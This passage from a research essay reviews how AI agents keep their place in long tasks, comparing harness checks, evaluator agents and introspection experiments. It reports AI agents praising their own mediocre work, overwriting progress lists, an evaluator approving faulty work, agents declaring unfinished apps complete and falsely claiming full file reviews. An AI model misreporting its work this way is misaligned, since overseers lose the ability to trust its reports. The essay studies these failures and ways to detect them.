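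Compaction can leave gaps in a record that are hard to see. A software blogger at slhck.info (2026) stopped relying on it because, on returning to a session, they couldn't easily tell what the summary had kept, what it had dropped and which assumptions had survived. The blogger now prefers an explicit handover document, which a person can read and correct before the next session starts.

False entries are harder to prevent, because the agent that did the work usually also writes the record. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. One remedy is to make an entry depend on a test. In instructions for a long unattended run, Anthropic tells Claude to run the project's tests before every commit (a saved version of the code) and never to commit code that breaks a passing test. If the tests are good and the agent follows the instruction, the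 commit history is better evidence of progress than a written log.

An agent could also damage the list. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference's account of a talk on this harness, Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown. JSON doesn't prevent such edits, but a harness could by keeping the list where the agent can't write to it.

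Another remedy is to have a separate agent check the work. In a later harness, Anthropic had a building agent and an evaluating agent agree on what "done" would mean before each stage, in one case with 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running app. In a test with a program for making video games, an agent working alone produced an app that looked finished, but the game didn't respond to input. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This is only one example, and the harness also included a planning agent, so the result can't be credited to the evaluator alone. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

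Xu and colleagues guard against false entries with software that keeps a short list of the model's recent guesses about the current step. It marks the old step as complete only when a new one makes up most of those guesses, so a single misread image can't change the record. When they removed this check, step accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent, which suggests that wrong entries led to further mistakes. The check doesn't protect against persistent errors, and because the published procedure only adds steps, a false entry that gets past the check stays in the record.

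A correct record, such as a feature list, is of little use unless the agent or the harness reads it before the agent stops. This is why a new session could declare a half-built app complete. The best of Wang and colleagues' stopping rules avoided this problem by having the harness do the checking.

### Good notes or self-localisation

Suppose the migration agent starts a new session, finds a file that lists step four as next, and carries out step four. It has acted correctly, but it only had to read the file and follow it. Only the agent that wrote the file had to know where it was in the task. If the harness shows the agent one step at a time, correct behaviour isn't even evidence that it could read a record.

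An agent has to do more to work out where it is in the task when the file contains only a log of commands, because it must use the plan to identify the next step. It has to do even more when the file is wrong. If the file lists the comparison as done, but the agent inspects the server, finds files missing and goes back to the copy, it can't have found the right step from the notes.

Researchers could therefore test self-localisation by removing the record or planting a false entry in it. Some of the experiments above come close to this. Agents bought fewer of the right products when Ma and colleagues gave them random progress estimates, and the model identified fewer steps correctly when Xu and colleagues let unconfirmed guesses into the record. Both results suggest that models don't reliably disregard wrong information about progress, even when they have other evidence.

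An agent can also keep its place when its progress reports contain almost no information. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter model that gave estimates without hindsight succeeded about three times out of four, even though in nearly every run at least half of its progress estimates were within a percentage point of the previous one. It evidently didn't need informative estimates to choose the right actions, presumably because the page and its earlier clicks were enough.

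Another informal test is to remove part of a harness when a new model comes out. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic dropped the fresh starts between sessions. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into stages, and found that the model often no longer needed the evaluator for tasks that had previously required it. Anthropic warns that the assumptions built into a harness about what a model can't do become outdated as models improve. These models may be better at keeping their place, but they may also just be better programmers, and they still had a written specification to work from.

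An agent can read a record correctly without applying it to itself. Nachkov and colleagues asked their agent to find a program in its folder that answers user queries, and to say what the user's next query would be. The program was the agent's own code. The agent found the list of queries and correctly gave the one after the query it was working on. But it failed on questions that asked about "you", and didn't seem to connect the code with itself. The harness partly made up for this by inserting short messages before key steps, such as an instruction to generate the task now. When the agent then did the right thing at the right time, it was partly because of those messages.

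## Whether the reports come from introspection or from reading the record

A correct progress report doesn't show whether the model used its own internal state or only the transcript. It would be better evidence of introspection if the model reported its position more accurately than a second model given the same transcript.

### The observer comparison

A task with ten steps would be enough for a test. Experimenters could stop an agent, A, at a random point and ask which step it will do next. They could give the same transcript to an observer, B, and ask it which step A will do next. Then they would let A continue and check both answers against the step it does.

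A result can decide between two explanations only if they predict different outcomes, a point that *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) makes about experiments on reasoning. Most runs here would not separate the two explanations, because if the log shows five finished steps and A is about to do step six, both models should say six. The useful runs are those in which A is about to do the wrong step, as gpt-oss-120b did when it jumped from round 39 of MD5 to round 48. Suppose the log shows five finished steps but A goes on to step seven. If A's report draws on the same internal state as its actions, A should say seven more often than B does. If A works out its answer from the log, it should say six, as B does, and then do step seven.

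A might also beat B simply by being better at reading logs. To rule this out, the experimenters would have the two models swap roles. The figures below are invented, and show how often each prediction might be right:

| Hypothesis | A predicts A | B predicts A | A predicts B | B predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the record equally well | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both read the record, and A reads it better | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
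| Each has privileged access to itself | 80% | 65% | 65% | 80% |

B would need to see everything A sees, including A's chain of thought, or A could do better than B just by having more to read. B should also be as similar to A as possible, because two similar models may tend to make the same mistakes.

A could have an advantage over B even though it computes its hidden states from a transcript that B also has. Only an exact copy of A would compute the same states. If A keeps a marker of its position in its middle layers, it could use that marker directly, while B, a different model, would have to infer the position from the text. Privileged access would then give A a better way to reach the answer, without any extra information.

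A stricter version of the test changes the hidden states and leaves the text alone. The experimenters could copy hidden states from a run in which A has done seven steps into a run in which it has done four. If A's report comes from the record, it will still answer four, but if it comes from an internal marker, the answer should move towards seven. When Dai and Fan made similar edits, some models' answers moved, but a model that could reason first usually reread the text and undid the change. So the same model might report from its internal state when it answers at once, and from the record when it can reason first.

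### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a different kind of self-knowledge. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing the answer first. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common property.

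The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, as in the last row of the table above, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

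In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't train it on any new predictions about itself. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour more often (35.4 per cent) than its old behaviour (21.7 per cent).

The advantage was limited to short answers. The trained models did no better than guessing when the property depended on a long response, such as the main character of a story or the length of the response itself. The failure on length fits agents' poor forecasts of their remaining work. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer and then reading off the property, which would be feasible for one word but not for a whole story. If that is right, an agent couldn't simulate the rest of a ten-step task but might be able to simulate its next step. The observer comparison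 therefore tests the kind of fact on which an advantage is most likely.

Another explanation for the advantage is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its predictions might fit its own behaviour best even without any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed an experiment to control for this. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

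One task used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference for the first sentence over the second is

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. If it finds the first sentence ten times as probable, Δ is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). The researchers also asked each model in a prompt which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. They then correlated the stated preferences of every model with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. A model with privileged access should match its own probabilities better than its similarity to other models would predict.

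None of the evidence pointed to introspection. The more alike two models were, the better the stated preferences of one matched the probabilities of the other. But a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities slightly less well than this trend would predict. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25. A second task, choosing the better next word in a text, gave the same result, even for strings of random words, where there was no correct answer that could lead the models to agree.

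The two studies' results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. The two groups disagree about whether the advantage after training comes from introspection or from similarity. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result. Repeating the training with a nearly identical model as the observer would be a good way to settle the disagreement.

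*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does conclude that newer frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. Its tests, called Introspect-Bench, are designed to separate a model's knowledge of itself from what an outsider could infer. The ability didn't transfer easily between models or tasks. Even if the conclusion holds, a model's tendencies stay the same while its position in a task changes with every step, so it could know that it usually checks its work without knowing whether it has done so this time.

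The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests more broadly what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. Binder and colleagues tested their trained models on the dataset and found an improvement on one task, which involved predicting tokens, but no consistent improvement on the others. Training a model to predict its own answers doesn't seem to give it a general awareness of its situation, so it would be surprising if it gave the model a sense of where it is in a task.

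### When "introspection" is the right word

Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's description of the process behind its own creative writing isn't introspection. In their other example, a model correctly infers its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, though presumably without conscious experience.

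A high temperature produces stranger text, so a model, or anyone else, can infer the temperature by reading what the model wrote. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model must have some advantage over an outsider. In its experiments, models wrote factual or crazy sentences about subjects such as elephants and unicorns. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that saw the same prompt and text could infer the temperature at least as accurately as the model that wrote the text.

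That is the observer comparison with temperature in place of position, and the model that wrote the text had no advantage. A progress report resembles a temperature report, since finished steps leave traces in the transcript that any reader can use. But the transcript may state the position explicitly, while it gives only indirect evidence of the temperature.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that learns about its state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must internally represent the fact about itself before stating it, rather than output a word that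 happens to be active.

By this standard, an agent that counts the finished steps in its log isn't introspecting, even if its count is accurate. Much of a progress report couldn't be introspective, because it describes things outside the agent, such as whether the files have reached the new server. The agent could at most introspect on things like which step it is set to do next, or whether it meant its last command as step four or as a second attempt at step three.

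### Changing the state and leaving the text alone

Lindsey's own experiments meet the third requirement by changing a model's hidden states directly. Anthropic first described them in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The experimenters compare the model's hidden states on different prompts to find a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread". They then add the vector to the model's hidden states during a conversation and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The text contains no sign of the injection, so an observer who read it could only guess whether there had been one.

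At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. To count as a success, a reply had to report detecting something before it mentioned the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey stresses that the model usually fails, and that other details in its replies, such as what the injection supposedly felt like, may be invented.

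Another experiment is closer to an agent's situation. The experimenters inserted a random word into the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if they had injected the word's concept into the model's hidden states on the text before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the right one only after the reply, didn't have the same effect. So the model's answer depended on something like its earlier intentions, not only on the text.

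An agent could use the same ability to tell whether an entry in its log is its own work or a colleague's. It might also recognise a repeated command as a retry, where an observer would see only two identical lines. But the ability was unreliable even with single words, and an agent would have to use it across many steps.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The models again detected injections without any false alarms, although there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. Detection peaked at 53.9 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 31.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, counting only coherent replies. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time. Lederman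 and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what.

They also found that many of the yes answers were spurious. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often to the real question than to any of these controls, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some introspection takes place. But the effect is much smaller than the raw detection rates suggest.

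Detection may depend heavily on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model speaks as the trained assistant, and they attribute it largely to training after pretraining. They also cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuning raised detection to 95.5 per cent, and the model named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time. It isn't clear that such a model would be any better at reporting states that arise in ordinary work.

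*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to reporting a position. Models read nine numbered sentences while the experimenters altered the hidden states on one of them, and then had to give that sentence's number. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The final version of OLMo 3 32B, without any training as an assistant, got 89.6 per cent right. A linear probe on its hidden states got 99.1 per cent.

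Rubin and colleagues found that this task is easier than it looks. A probe identified the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11.3 per cent when they shuffled the labels, because a large disturbance leaves traces at later tokens. Reporting where the disturbance occurred may therefore require much less than a general ability to inspect one's own computation. The model's accuracy also depended on the set-up, falling to 37.7 per cent when the experimenters made the alteration six layers later.

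Two other studies they cite raise related doubts. Singh and colleagues showed that models can solve some introspection tasks using cues in the input or by detecting a general abnormality. Tang and colleagues showed that an accurate report of an internal signal may rely on another signal that correlates with it. Similarly, a model that correctly reports "step eight" might be responding to the transcript's length, which usually grows with each step, much as the progress probes may have been detecting token position. Experimenters could test this by making some steps long and others short.

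### Describing a method and reporting a step

The best-known case of a model misdescribing itself comes from arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the one, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

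The model had been trained on many explanations of carrying, and could give a correct one that did not describe how it had added the numbers itself. This resembles the problem Perry and Lewis described, since the model could describe a process without placing itself in it. But their professor and insomniac lacked a belief about where they were in events that were really happening, whereas the model described steps that never took place.

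The addition question was also about mechanism, so to answer it correctly the model would have needed access to its own circuits, which the transcript doesn't record. A question about which step comes next is about progress, and in most agent work the transcript records the steps. An agent can therefore report its progress perfectly without knowing how its network chose each command. The addition result is no reason to distrust a report that three files have been copied when the log shows three copies.

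When a task's steps are internal, a question about progress can assume a step the model never performs. If someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku during an addition whether it had carried the one yet, no answer would be right, because its circuits have no carrying step. Similarly, an agent that says "I kept count as I went" is making a claim about how it knows its place, and it might say so because people usually keep count.

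A model can also write what progress reports usually say, without drawing on the record or on an internal state. A careful file review normally ends with a statement that the reviewer read every file, so a model may produce that statement whether or not it read them all. This would explain some of the false claims of complete reviews in OverclaimBench. An observer that saw only the task, and not the transcript, might predict such a report quite well. Adding this observer to the comparison would show how much of a progress report is just what such reports usually contain.

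### Four explanations for a wrong report

A wrong progress report might mean that the model has no usable representation of its position. It might have one that doesn't reach the report, or know its position and not report it. Or it might be right about what it has done and wrong about the state of the world. In idealised form, these predict different results:

| Explanation | Next action | Answer to a direct question | Observer's answer from the same transcript |
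|---|---|---|---|
| No usable representation | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Representation doesn't reach the report | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Known but not reported | Right | Right | Right |
| Mistake about the world | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Real cases will be less clear-cut. For example, a model with no representation of its position can still take the right next action if the text makes that action obvious.

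The MD5 runs are the strongest case for a missing representation of position, since the model skipped ahead even though the transcript showed which round came next. The model might have had the right position in its hidden states and failed to use it. It would still have lacked a *usable* representation, but the repair would be different. The claim that it lacked a usable representation would be wrong if editing a position marker changed the model's actions in the same runs in which it misreported its position.

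A model may represent something that doesn't reach its report. The list counts are an obvious candidate, because a probe could read them more accurately than the model could state them. Lederman and Mahowald found a clearer example. In trials where their models denied detecting an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, and the later layers then suppressed this. The injection had the opposite effect on unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result.

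One result from Rubin and colleagues is weak evidence for this explanation. Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time while the model answered at chance. But a model at that stage probably can't answer many questions of any kind, and the probe had learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. The explanation would lose support if changing the supposed representation didn't affect what the model did.

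A model that knows its position may not report it because it forgets, prefers to act, or is hiding something. The best evidence for this explanation is that telling models the true stage hardly improved their scripted stage reports. Wang also cites evidence that hidden states can show whether a model's answer will be correct before it has written the relevant reasoning, so a model can have information well before it states it. The simplest check is to ask the model directly. If it gives the same wrong answer, as six models did after wrongly reporting completion, forgetting is ruled out, and the model either doesn't know its position or is concealing it.

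The last explanation is that the agent lacks information about the world. For example, an agent might run a copy command, get no error and report that the files had moved when they hadn't. It has kept track of its place in the plan and the commands it ran, so a test of introspection would find nothing wrong. Its mistake is about the server. Chen and colleagues' robot experiments provide some support for this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer false reports once it was told when an object was out of reach. But if the transcript did contain evidence of the failure, and an observer read it correctly, missing information about the world can't be the only cause of the agent's mistake.

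Experimenters could start sorting these out with the false claims in OverclaimBench. The transcript shows which files the agent opened, so they could give it to a second model and ask which files were left unopened. If the second model also failed, the transcript may just be hard to read, as it may have been for the judges in Advani's study. If it succeeded, the experimenters could ask the agent the same question before it wrote its report. An agent that listed the unopened files correctly and then claimed to have read everything could tell where it was but misreported it. One that couldn't list them would have lost track of its work, even though it had access to the record.
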